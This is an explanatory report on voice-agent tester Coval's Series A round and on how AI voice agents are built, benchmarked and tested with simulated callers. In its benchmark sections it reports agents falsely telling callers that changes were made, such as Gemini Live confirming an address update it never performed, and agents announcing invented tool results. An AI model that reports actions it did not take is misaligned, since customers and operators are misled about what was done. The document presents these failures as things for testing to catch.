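# Coval's $28 million funding round and the testing of AI voice agents

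## The funding round, the company and how a voice agent works

Coval is a San Francisco company that sells software for testing AI voice agents to businesses that build or run them. A voice agent is a program that holds spoken conversations, usually by telephone, and can do things for the caller, such as change a booking. Before an agent goes live, Coval's software calls it using AI programs that play customers, and scores the calls. After launch, the software scores the agent's calls with real customers.

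On 24 June 2026 Coval (2026) announced that it had raised $28 million in a Series A, the usual name for a young company's first large round of venture capital. Investors in such a round buy newly issued shares. The venture capital firm Norwest led the round, joined by Base10 Partners, Twilio Ventures and Y Combinator. Twilio Ventures is the investment arm of Twilio, which sells telephone infrastructure for voice agents. Y Combinator is a start-up programme that admits companies in batches, and Coval was in the summer 2024 batch.

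Sources differ slightly on who invested. A 23 June post by Coval's founder, Brooke Hopkins, also lists MaC Ventures and Swift Ventures, according to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a page of machine-written digests of Coval's blog. The end of the press release lists Swift, but not MaC, among the firms that have funded Coval to date.

Coval plans to spend the money on more staff in sales and solutions engineering (fitting the product to a particular customer's systems). It also plans to improve the product with more detailed simulation, connections to more outside software, and better tools for human review and monitoring. The release does not break down the spending. Because it gives no valuation, an outsider cannot tell what share of the company the $28 million bought.

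Norwest's *She Helped Prove Self-Driving Cars Could Work. Now She's Tackling Voice AI* (2026), the lead investor's account of the deal, divides Coval's product into three parts: simulation before launch, monitoring of live calls, and labelling, in which people check and correct the automatic scores. The checked calls become new test scenarios. Customers can also use the test results as a release gate, which stops a new version of an agent from going live unless its results reach a set level.

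### One spoken request, step by step

A patient might call a clinic and ask its voice agent to move her Thursday appointment to next Tuesday, after three o'clock. In the design that Coval's release describes, the agent would handle this call with separate models for listening, reasoning and speaking.

A speech recogniser turns the sound into text while the patient is still talking. The agent also has to work out when she has finished. A pause after "Tuesday" may be the end of the request or a breath before "after three o'clock", and an agent that answers too soon talks over the rest of her request. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, called this turn detection "one of the hardest problems in voice AI" in 2025. Its first turn-detection model was trained only on written English. Some newer recognisers, such as Deepgram's Flux Multilingual, both transcribe speech and detect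 when the speaker has finished.

The text then goes to a language model, the AI model that determines what the agent says and does. The model also receives the clinic's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as a search of the appointment calendar. The model can access the calendar only through these tools, so it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the function and fills in the details. Here, the request is to search for free slots on Tuesday from 15:00. Ordinary code runs the search and adds the results, say 15:20 and 16:40, to the model's input. The model then writes a sentence offering those two times.

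Speech synthesis turns that sentence into sound, often starting before the model has finished writing it. When the patient picks 15:20, the agent repeats the same steps, and this time the tool call changes the booking. The spoken confirmation is separate from the change in the calendar, so a model can write "I've moved your appointment" without having made the tool call, and the patient would hear nothing wrong.

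Each stage adds to latency, the wait between the end of the caller's speech and the start of the reply. In an invented but plausible example, a turn with no tool call might take 1.1 seconds: 0.4 to decide that the caller has finished, 0.5 for the language model and 0.2 for the first sound. If the agent has to check a calendar, the lookup might add 0.3 seconds, and running the model again to read the result might add another 0.5, bringing the wait to 1.9 seconds.

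Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If the recogniser writes "Thursday" when the patient said "Tuesday", the language model can reason correctly and still book the wrong day. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026) gives the example of a misheard confirmation code, which makes even perfect reasoning afterwards worthless. It also describes two faults that checking the facts alone would not catch: reading a long list of options aloud to someone who cannot skim it, and giving a correct answer too late to be usable. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* warns that a transcript can look complete even when the recogniser has changed or dropped some of the words.

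The problem remains even when error rates are low. According to Plushcap, Microsoft claims that its recogniser MAI-Transcribe-1 gets an average of 3.8 words in a hundred wrong across 25 languages. If each character in a six-character booking code had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the recogniser would get the whole code right about 79% of the time (0.962 to the sixth power), and about one caller in five would have to repeat it. Accuracy on real codes may be higher or lower, because some letters sound alike and callers spell codes out in different ways.

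A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound without needing a written transcript in between. It can therefore respond to what a transcript leaves out, such as a hesitant or angry tone, and it avoids the handovers between separate models. Such models are arriving quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Boson AI, a start-up in Santa Clara, was about to release its first, Higgs RealTime. For testers, the main difference is in diagnosing failures. In a chain of separate models, an engineer can read the transcript to see whether the recogniser or the language model went wrong. A single model may produce no such intermediate text, though the recording and any tool calls remain.

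### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that at one point in the clinic call, the next token determines whether the agent searches the calendar straight away (a 70% chance), asks which Thursday appointment the patient means (20%) or asks for her date of birth (10%). If ten patients made exactly the same request, the chance that the agent would search the calendar straight away in all ten calls is 0.7 to the tenth power, or just under 3%.

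Developers can narrow the spread with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the three figures, which rescale to about 91%, 7% and 2%. The chance of ten identical choices rises to about 38%. At temperatures close to zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time.

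That still does not make telephone calls repeatable. Nobody says a sentence the same way twice, and noise from a passing lorry may change one word of the transcript, which changes the model's input and therefore all its probabilities. The calendar will have different gaps tomorrow. The supplier of the language model may also replace it with a new version, and Norwest notes that such an update can break a call that worked the week before. Norwest goes too far in writing that agents never give the same output twice, since a reply with a 70% chance will come up often, but the clinic cannot count on getting that reply.

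A single good test call therefore shows that an agent can handle a request, but very little about how often it will. To measure this, Coval uses what it calls probabilistic evaluation. According to *Brooke Hopkins*, AI Engineer's conference biography of Coval's founder, the software runs many plausible conversations and measures how consistently the agent completes the task. Repeated failures point to a weakness in the agent, while a single failure may be a fluke.

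### From Waymo to the seed round

Hopkins studied computer science and mathematics at New York University and then worked on voice technology for Google Assistant. In 2020 she joined Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. By her own account in Y Combinator's *Coval*, she wrote the first versions of Waymo's dataset storage and led the evaluation job infrastructure team, which built the tools engineers used to launch and run tests. Waymo's engineers ran each change to the car's code in simulation, and Coval says it applies the same discipline to conversations. Norwest, which has just invested in Coval, credits her in a headline with helping to prove that self-driving cars could work. The narrower claim, that she built and ran testing systems at Waymo, is consistent across the accounts.

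She founded Coval in 2024. Its first significant outside funding was a seed round, a small investment that pays for a start-up's early work. Coval (2024) reported that MaC Ventures led the $3.3 million round and that the other investors included General Catalyst, Y Combinator, Fortitude Ventures, Pioneer Fund and Lombard Street Ventures. The post is dated 23 January 2024, but Startup Intros' *Coval raised $3.3M Seed venture round* (2025) gives the same day in 2025. The later year fits better, since Coval entered Y Combinator only in the summer of 2024.

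According to the June release, Coval has raised $31 million since its launch. This matches the $31.3 million total of the seed round and the Series A, but other sources imply higher totals. An undated job advertisement, Y Combinator's *Account Executive*, mentions a "$6M seed round", which would bring the total to $34 million. Startup Intros lists two rounds and $3.8 million raised by the time of the seed announcement, which would bring it to $31.8 million. Coval's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), repeated the $31 million figure in July, but neither the firm nor the release gave a breakdown, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

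### What Coval says of itself

Coval has over 60 customers, including Zoom, according to the June release. It is unclear from the release how many of them pay or how heavily they use the software. Norwest says Coval has also worked with the AI search company Perplexity. Zoom and Deepgram, which makes speech recognition software, praise Coval in the release, but neither gives a figure for what Coval's tests achieved.

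Coval says its customers reduce manual quality checking "by up to 30x". A team that spent 30 hours a week listening to calls would then spend one. But Coval does not say whether it counts hours, calls or staff, or what the customers were doing before. "Up to" also means the figure describes the best case, so the claim would be true if one customer had achieved a 30-fold reduction and all the others a twofold one.

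For the second multiple, Coval writes in the release that customers "increase voice agent deployment times by up to 10x", which literally means that launches take up to ten times as long. Fierce Healthcare's *Coval raises $28M series A to address AI voice agent reliability, compliance* kept that wording, while SiliconANGLE's *Coval raises $28M as enterprises push voice agents into production* (2026) changed it to launches as much as ten times faster, which is surely what Coval meant. Coval doesn't give the original launch time, so the claim could describe a cut from ten weeks to one or from ten days to one.

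Coval says its revenue has also grown tenfold in a year, but it had not shared the actual amount, according to The Next Web's *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*. Tenfold growth could mean a rise from $100,000 to $1 million or from $1 million to $10 million. The job advertisement makes the same claim, but it is undated and does not mention the Series A, so it may refer to a different twelve months. It describes a company of nine people closing six-figure deals with Fortune 500 companies. That gives some idea of scale, but revenue would differ greatly depending on whether there were a handful of such deals or several dozen.

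Coval's press release says that the company "runs tens of millions of evaluations", but it gives no period and doesn't define an evaluation. The Next Web reported this as tens of millions of simulated tests "on a voice agent", which suggests that each agent goes through that many. The release doesn't support that reading. The total may also include scores for real calls, and one call can receive several scores. As a hypothetical example, if Coval had run 20 million evaluations and applied ten measures to each call, it would have scored two million calls, or about 33,000 for each of 60 customers. The number of test calls that any one agent has faced could therefore be far lower than the headline number.

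### Announcements since June 2026

Coval has since moved from testing agents towards improving them. In a post of 29 June, summarised by Plushcap, the company set out a plan for software that finds a fault in an agent, proposes a repair, carries it out and measures the result. A partnership with Phonely, a voice-agent company from the same Y Combinator batch and one of Coval's earliest customers, puts part of this into practice. According to destinationCRM's *Coval Partners with Phonely for Self Improving Agents*, Coval evaluates real customer calls, and the findings go back into Alma, Phonely's language model for voice, to retrain the agent. This could shorten the time between a fault and its repair. However, the scores that guide the retraining may also be used to judge whether it worked. If Coval's measures miss some kind of bad call, the retraining will not correct it and the next round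 of scores will not reveal it.

The company's September posts were more technical. In one, Hopkins and Tianshu Cheng of Baseten, which hosts AI models for other companies, discussed when a voice-agent team should switch from renting models through a shared service to running them on dedicated machines. Another, according to Plushcap (2026), reported on an automatic system for reviewing code changes. The system caught only about one in nine of the defects that led human reviewers to block a change, and evaluating it also revealed mislabelled test data and infrastructure failures that looked like model failures. AI Engineer's *Coval*, a company profile last checked on 27 August, shows no funding round after the Series A.

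## How often voice agents fail, in published tests and in service

Coval's business depends on voice agents failing often enough for companies to pay someone to find the faults early. In 2026 several groups independent of Coval published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for comparing agents. In the second half of the year, the best agents completed between 45% and 95% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Much of that spread comes from differences in how hard the tasks are and what counts as success.

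### How a benchmark decides whether a call succeeded

In the usual benchmark, a simulated caller like Coval's talks to the voice agent over an audio link. The agent works with a small invented database, such as one of customers and orders, and can change it only through its tools. The benchmark's designers work out in advance what the database should contain after a correct call, and software compares the actual records with these when the call ends.

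*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a hash, a short code computed from the entire contents of the database. If the agent made a wrong change, missed one or made an extra one, the two codes differ and the call fails, whatever the agent said it had done.

The rule gives no partial credit, so an agent that makes three of four required changes scores zero, as does one that never answers. It can also pass an agent that misinforms the caller, because the records do not show what the agent said. For example, an agent could change a flight correctly but misquote the fee. Most benchmarks therefore check some of the agent's words too. In the τ-Voice benchmark, an agent passes a call only if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the caller the required information, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice*.

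### One failed call

τ-Voice (τ is the Greek letter tau) comes from Princeton University and Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. In one of its retail tasks, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, give the simulated caller the name Mei Patel and two problems. She has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that is too hard for her child and wants the easiest one with the fewest pieces. She also thinks she mistyped her address and wants it put right everywhere. A correct call makes four changes to the database: the exchange of the jigsaw, and a new address on her profile and on each of two open orders.

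In one call, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 talked over the opening words of a caller who had a Chinese accent and was standing in a busy street. It then searched for her account under an email address she had never given, and found nothing. She could not remember her email, so she spelled out her name and postcode, and after a minute the agent had found her account.

She asked to deal with the jigsaw first. The agent found the order and offered her a 500-piece puzzle instead. She said yes, heard nothing for five seconds and moved on to her address. The agent read out 443 Maple Drive, she corrected it to 445, and the agent changed the address in her profile. When she asked for the same address on all her orders, the agent offered to update one of the two orders. She agreed, and it told her that the address "has been updated". She thanked it and hung up three minutes into the call.

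The agent had never made the tool call for that order. It also had not exchanged the jigsaw or changed the other order, so it had made only one of the four changes and failed the task. A real shop would have sent the wrong jigsaw to the wrong house, and the customer would have had no reason to call back until it failed to arrive.

### How much of a text agent's ability survives a phone call

τ-Voice has 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. Text agents can attempt the same tasks in writing, so the two kinds of agent are directly comparable. In writing, GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks. GPT-4.1, which does not, completed 54%.

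Ray and colleagues tested three speech-to-speech models released between December 2025 and February 2026. On a clear line, with an American caller who never interrupted, Google's model completed 31% of the tasks, OpenAI's 49% and xAI's 51%. Under realistic conditions, with background noise, a range of accents and callers who interrupted, the figures fell to 26%, 35% and 38%. The three models' scores under these conditions were between 30% and 45% of GPT-5's score.

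Most of the drop from text to voice appeared even on a clear line. xAI's model scored 34 points below GPT-5 there, and realistic conditions lowered its score by only about 12 more. Thinking time probably explains part of the gap, because a text agent can reason silently for a long time, while a caller who hears silence soon wonders whether the line has gone dead. The best voice agent on a clear line was only three points behind GPT-4.1.

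Ray and colleagues added one realistic factor at a time to the retail tasks to see which reduced the agents' performance. "Turn-taking" in the table covers callers who interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm", cough or speak to someone else in the room.

| Share of retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
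| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but that result depends on xAI's model, which lost 18 points. The other two models lost more points from turn-taking than from accents. The four-point drop from noise could be partly chance, since it amounts to about five calls in 114 tasks. When Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks a second time, OpenAI's model averaged 67.5% on a clear line over both runs, which implies about 64% in the second. The model's score therefore changed more between two identical tests than it did when they added noise.

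The accents came from speech synthesis, and Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive. Bogavelli and colleagues tested agents with French-accented callers. For agents built as a chain of separate models, the task completion rate fell by 10 points on average and by 17 for the worst agent. With coffee-shop noise as well, the average loss was 19 points. Accents caused no significant loss of accuracy in the three speech-to-speech models they tested. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, lost 11 points to accents in τ-Voice, so results for one accent may not apply to others.

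A low score could also reflect faults in the test. Two people reviewed 91 failed τ-Voice calls to find the first serious mistake in each. The agent made it in 77 calls and the simulated caller in 14, so the test itself may have caused about one failure in seven. The most common obstacle was verifying the caller's identity, because agents got names and emails wrong even when callers spelled them out. Synthetic voices do not seem to be the main problem, since *FDB v3 demo* reports a best score of 60%, for GPT-Realtime, on a benchmark that used recordings of real people.

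### What harder tests found

EVA-Bench, from the software company ServiceNow, shows how much an agent's success rate depends on the definition of success. It covers 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare staff administration and IT support. To pass on accuracy, an agent must leave the right records, stay within the company's policies and the facts, and pronounce details such as codes and amounts correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the right records in 74% of calls but passed on accuracy in only 47%. The other 27% of calls failed on accuracy but would have counted as successes if only the database had been checked.

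Bogavelli and colleagues also score the caller's experience, based on whether the agent speaks at the right moment, keeps its answers short and moves the conversation along. None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate, a chain built around GPT-5.4, passed on accuracy in 50% of calls but on experience in under 1%, largely because of its timing. Its replies took more than five seconds on average when it used a tool. Faster chains were less accurate.

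Chains whose speech recognisers got more names, dates and codes right also tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.93 across seven systems). Chains that transcribed fewer than 70% of these details correctly completed 37% of their tasks, and the others completed 60%. The sample is small, and better recognisers may be paired with better language models, but the pattern fits the way errors pass from the recogniser to later steps in the chain.

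Real callers often want several things at once. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 100 calls to an electricity company, each with two to four requests. The best agent on their earlier benchmark, which covered credit card support, completed 71% of the calls. On the new one, published in September, 14 agents completed between 17.3% and 44.7%. xAI's Grok Voice scored highest at 44.7%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Live at 40.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 39.2%, but the margins of error for these three overlap.

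Meyer and colleagues chose these calls for difficulty, so they are harder than the calls an electricity company ordinarily gets. In development runs, a reference agent handled 84% of single requests. If its errors on each request were independent, it would have completed about 59% of calls with three requests and 50% of calls with four. It actually completed 63% and 25%. The groups contained different tasks, so the number of requests may not be the only reason for the drop at four. But Meyer and colleagues did see cases where a caller confirmed an action, then raised something else, and the agent forgot the action.

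In tests by Meyer and colleagues, agents completed 38.7% of calls in a quiet room and 41.4% with street noise, but only 8.6% with a television on. Many treated the newsreader as the caller, either answering the broadcast or breaking off their own replies to listen to it. A company that tests only with traffic noise would miss this fault. The agents' settings also affected the results, and the researchers had left noise reduction off for at least two of them.

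The simulated callers also often mistook failed calls for successful ones. They considered their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those had failed. A language model judged success from the transcript and the record of tool calls, and Meyer and colleagues dropped 402 of 4,200 calls because of faults in the test. They work for Veris AI, whose simulation platform ran the calls, so they have a commercial interest in showing that agents need testing. Even so, the finding matches what happened to Mei Patel, and it is a problem for any company that judges its agent by asking callers whether they got what they wanted.

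Subject matter makes a large difference too. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) tested five speech-to-speech models in 3,825 conversations covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. The best model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of the tasks. One model's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% depending on the subject, though the same kinds of conversation occurred in all the office settings. A good result in banking is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do in insurance.

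The navigation tasks don't use a database. The agent has a map and guides a pedestrian to a doorway, but it has no tool for finding out which way the pedestrian is facing. It has to translate "head east" into "turn around", and the pedestrian may have passed the corner by the time it finishes the sentence. An attempt succeeds if the pedestrian is standing at the right door when the call ends and took a reasonably direct route. No model succeeded in more than 53% of attempts.

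*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November and the newest of these benchmarks, tests how agents handle callers who change their minds. A Tencent team gave five commercial agents five requests at once, then changed what it had asked for while the tools were still running. The agents reported every result in 80% of cases on average when nothing changed, but in only 59% when the caller added a sixth request. When they failed, they usually dealt with the new request but lost track of an old one. Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live sometimes announced invented results before the tools had finished.

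He and colleagues also had callers interrupt a five-item report with a question. All five agents answered the question, but some never went back to the report. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 never resumed it and left out 80% of the items overall. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released to developers four months later, resumed in 90% of cases and left out 7% of the items. So this fault is not inherent in voice agents, though a company still running GPT-Realtime-2 would have it.

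### Which scores are out of date

The τ-Voice figures from March no longer describe the best agents. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the top score on the same tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, about 79% of what the best text models scored. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons before it speaks, achieved the April score. By the end of October, as He and colleagues note, Sierra's leaderboard showed GPT-Live-1 at 84.7% on the English tasks, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored in text.

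Part of the explanation is that GPT-Live-1 passes difficult reasoning and tool calls to a text model while it keeps the conversation going. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) reports the company's best results when GPT-Live-1 is paired with GPT-6 Astra. If a lack of thinking time caused much of the original gap, this design should close it.

Scores have risen, but the size of the rise depends on who runs the test. BestHub's *First End-to-End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that the comparison company Artificial Analysis got 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 on the 278 tasks, about 15 points below its score on Sierra's leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now uses a new version of the test, τ-Voice 2.0, and notes that GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions beyond those all the agents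 share.

Differences between benchmarks are larger still. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top task success rate of 94.7% among speech-to-speech models. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, at its "High" setting, was second at 91.5%. The same model completed 43% of the tasks in DuplexWorld and 38% in the electricity company benchmark. Some of the difference may come from settings, but most of it probably comes from the tasks. A clinic can't use any of these figures to predict how often its own agent will fail, so it has reason to test the agent on the calls it will handle, whether it buys the test from Coval or builds it in-house.

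### Agents answering real calls

There is less evidence from live service, and most of it comes from companies that sell voice agents. xAI's Grok Voice answers sales and support calls for Starlink, the satellite internet service of xAI's owner, SpaceX. The Daily Pac's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) repeats xAI's claims that the agent resolves 70% of support enquiries without human help and that one in five callers with a sales enquiry buys during the call.

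If those figures are right, this is a substantial success, because a single agent does the work with 28 different tools. But much depends on what "resolved" means. If it covers every call that ends without a transfer to a person, Mei Patel's call would count. A company can check whether a call was resolved by looking for the change in its own records afterward, or by counting how many customers call back within a week about the same thing.

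Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, has been more cautious. In September it put an agent built by Sierra on broadband fault calls, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls*. The agent handles only routine problems, and customers can still reach a human adviser. These calls are a small share of the company's volume, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026), and the company plans to judge the agent by monitoring calls and asking customers. Tests before launch can show whether an agent follows the steps for diagnosing a dead router, and a small launch can also show which problems people ring about and how they describe them.

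At Speak, which makes a spoken language tutor, turn-based voice systems often treated a learner's pause as the end of an answer and interrupted. OpenAI says Speak found in early evaluations that GPT-Live-1 cut these interruptions by almost 80%. A test before launch could easily have revealed the problem if the simulated learners hesitated mid-sentence, as real ones do. Yelp, which uses the same model to take restaurant bookings and food orders, reports "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" but gives no number.

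It would be much harder to learn from simulated callers why real people hang up. Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists, analysed more than 450,000 calls to 503 of them. According to *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026), most hang-ups came in the first few seconds, before the caller had dealt with the AI. The receptionists' settings explained only about 13% of the differences in hang-up rates. Rates were lower where the greeting named the business, ended with a question and disclosed that the caller was speaking to an AI. The length of the greeting and the gender of the voice made no measurable difference.

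These are correlations, and businesses that write careful greetings may differ in other ways. But a simulated caller instructed to rebook an appointment will stay on the line through almost any greeting. Ray and colleagues say their simulated caller is more patient than real customers. To find out which greeting keeps people on the line, a business has to try several on real calls.

Outsiders can also test agents already in service by calling them. *Voice AI benchmark experiments* (2026), by Coval's competitor Cekura, describes 270 calls to nine live agents on different platforms. The agent on Bland's platform scored highest, at 92.8. The comparison covers qualities such as tone of voice, latency and recovery from interruptions, so the score is not the percentage of tasks the agent completed. An outside tester can hear what an agent says but normally cannot see whether it has, for example,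 changed a booking.

*Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (China Daily, 2026) reports that complaints about AI customer service are rising in China, though they are not confined to voice agents. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. Asked about their biggest frustration, 25.9% named a bot that does not understand them and 22.8% named long waits. Only 13.6% trusted an AI with a complex request, but 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten, a level that agents reach on only the easiest of the benchmarks discussed here.

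From 1 January 2027, Californians will have a legal right to speak to a human customer service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Companies will have to connect them within 15 minutes of the request or arrange a conversation within one business day. Before launch, a company can test whether its voice agent recognises such a request and transfers the call, including when the caller is shouting or has the television on.

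## The simulated caller

Coval's tests, like most of the benchmarks above, depend on a simulated caller, an AI program that plays the customer. Coval builds it from the same three parts as many voice agents: a speech recogniser, a language model and speech synthesis. Unlike a recording, the caller can therefore react to what the agent does, but it can also mishear the agent or drift from its instructions.

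### One test call from start to finish

One example in Coval's documentation is an employee who calls to book leave. To test an agent that handles such calls, a company first gives Coval the agent's phone number. The agent needs no changes, because the test call reaches it like any other. But a successful test call will actually book leave, so the company needs either a test copy of its leave system or an invented employee in the real one.

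Someone then writes the scenario, which gives the simulated caller its goal and background information. In Coval's example, the caller asks for leave on 21 and 22 March, waits for a confirmation and then asks to change the dates to 20 to 22 March. When the agent verifies her identity, she gives the first part of her email address as "emily", then corrects it to "emily dot marc". The author can also list expected behaviours for the scoring stage, such as reading the corrected address back to the caller.

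The two corrections make this a better test than a plain request. An agent might file the second request without cancelling the first, so the system deducts five days of leave instead of three. It might also get the dates right but keep the wrong email address, which could belong to somebody else.

The scenario gives no year, though, and in 2026 both 21 and 22 March fell on a weekend. A good agent might point out that an office worker needs no leave on those days. The instructions do not tell the caller how to answer, so the language model would have to improvise, and it might accept the point in one call and insist on the dates in the next. Coval advises customers to write detailed scenarios because the simulated caller follows them more closely. It also recommends having one test set, or collection of scenarios, for ordinary successful calls and another for awkward ones.

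The persona sets the caller's voice, accent, temper, tendency to interrupt and background noise. Coval keeps it separate from the scenario, so a company can have the same leave request come from a polite caller in a quiet room and an impatient one on a bus. Combining ten scenarios with five personas gives 50 different calls.

As of April 2026, Coval's documentation listed 27 voices and 19 background sounds, including heavy rain and a crying baby. The sounds did not include television, the most damaging noise in the electricity company benchmark, but did include airport announcements and crowd conversation, which also contain speech. A persona can interrupt about every 90, 45 or 30 seconds, or stay silent throughout the call to test what the agent does when nobody answers.

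The simulated caller conveys emotion only through its wording. An angry persona uses short, sharp sentences and phrases such as "I already told you this". The speech synthesis has no setting for anger, so the caller can be rude but cannot shout. A tester would need a recording or a human caller to find out whether an agent understands someone who is shouting.

When the customer starts the run, Coval dials the number and the two programs talk. The call ends when the conversation reaches a natural close, the caller achieves its aim or time runs out. The default time limit is 10 minutes and the maximum is 15. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, lists the endings that Coval distinguishes: completed, hang-up, too many turns and error.

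Coval then passes the recording and transcript on for scoring. To check whether the agent changed the leave record, the company has to send Coval a trace, which is a log of the agent's internal steps, or look at the record itself.

If a result looks odd, the customer can repeat the call, but the new result overwrites the old one. Coval warns of this and suggests a separate run for anyone who wants to keep the original. It gives "a flaky agent response" as one reason to repeat a call. Repeating makes sense when the line has failed, but the test should find an agent that mishandles one call in five. Someone who repeats one of that agent's failed calls has an 80% chance of replacing the failure with a pass.

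### What the telephone line does to the sound

A digital telephone line measures the sound wave thousands of times a second and sends the measurements as numbers. The highest frequency it can carry is half the number of measurements per second. Ordinary calls use narrowband audio, which takes 8,000 measurements a second (8 kHz) and so loses everything above 4,000 hertz. Wideband audio takes 16,000 and carries sound up to 8,000 hertz. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above 4,000 hertz, which is one reason people spelling a name over the telephone say "s for sugar".

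Narrowband calls also store each measurement less precisely. The usual telephone standard, G.711, uses 8 bits per measurement, with finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones, while Coval's wideband setting uses 16. A second of speech takes 64,000 bits in narrowband and 256,000 in wideband.

Coval offers wideband only for agents with a SIP address, which can receive calls over the internet. On an ordinary telephone number, the carrier's part of the route is narrowband, so wideband would make no difference. A company whose customers dial an ordinary number should therefore test through that number. A wideband test would give the recogniser clearer sound than it will get from customers, so the results would probably look too good.

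In the τ-Voice benchmark, even the "clear line" calls went through G.711 compression, so the scores do not show how much narrowband audio alone hurts performance. For the realistic calls, Ray and colleagues also dropped about 2% of the audio in simulated network faults and sometimes muffled the voice, as if the caller had turned away from the phone. They could repeat the same faults for every agent. When Coval calls a real number, network conditions vary from day to day, so the test is closer to real use but harder to repeat.

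Coval can also test a voice agent by text, without a call. This is useful for checking the agent's reasoning, but it removes some of the hardest parts of the leave call. In text, "emily.marc" arrives correctly spelled. On the telephone, "marc" and "mark" sound identical, so the agent has to ask for the spelling. A text test also cannot show whether the agent would mistake Emily's pause before "oh no" for the end of her turn and start looking up the wrong address. If the agent succeeds in text but fails by telephone, the cause is probably in its hearing, speech or timing.

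### Scripts, replays, load tests and human testers

A fixed script gives the caller the same lines in the same order every time. Coval offers this as a separate mode, with the lines read in the persona's voice. A script makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent and quickly shows if the new one has stopped asking for the email address. But if the agent asks whether the leave is paid or unpaid, the caller may reply with the email address because that is the next line. Coval's software checks for such divergences and can end the call early. The team then learns that the conversation left the expected path, but not whether the agent would have handled the call.

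Replaying a recorded call preserves the real customer's accent, mumbling and background noise. Coval accepts recordings of the caller's side and plays them to the agent unaltered. With a correct transcript for comparison, this is a good way to measure how many words the agent mishears.

But the customer in the recording was talking to a different agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that a new agent may respond differently from the original, so the old record does not show what the user should say at each turn. If the new leave agent asks for the email address before the dates, the replay will still give the dates first. A replay is therefore most reliable for the opening request, before the two conversations can diverge.

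A load test places many calls at once to see whether the system can cope. It might show that an agent which normally replies within a second takes four when 200 employees call on the same morning. Tests that place one call at a time will miss this kind of fault. Whether Emily gets the right dates hardly matters in a load test. Simulated callers can place the calls, but Coval allows only about 12 of its more realistic voices at a time, so a heavy load test needs the plainer ones.

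Human testers can find problems that nobody thought to put in a scenario. They can shout, hold the phone badly or notice that the agent sounds condescending. In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) call human testing the most faithful kind of test but note that it cannot be repeated for every change. At five minutes a call, the 50 combinations of scenario and persona would take one person more than four hours for each new version of the agent. Testers who make the same calls every week also get practice in talking to the agent that customers don't have.

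### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Developers train language models to be helpful and to write clearly, but these traits aren't typical of people who call to complain. If simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, an agent can pass its tests and still fail in service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons of simulated and real customers as scarce. Several followed in 2026, though most used typed chat instead of speech.

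The largest of these, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people in the United States play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A company relying on that model to simulate customers would have expected about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, when the rate with people was about 36.

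The models also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain wording, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

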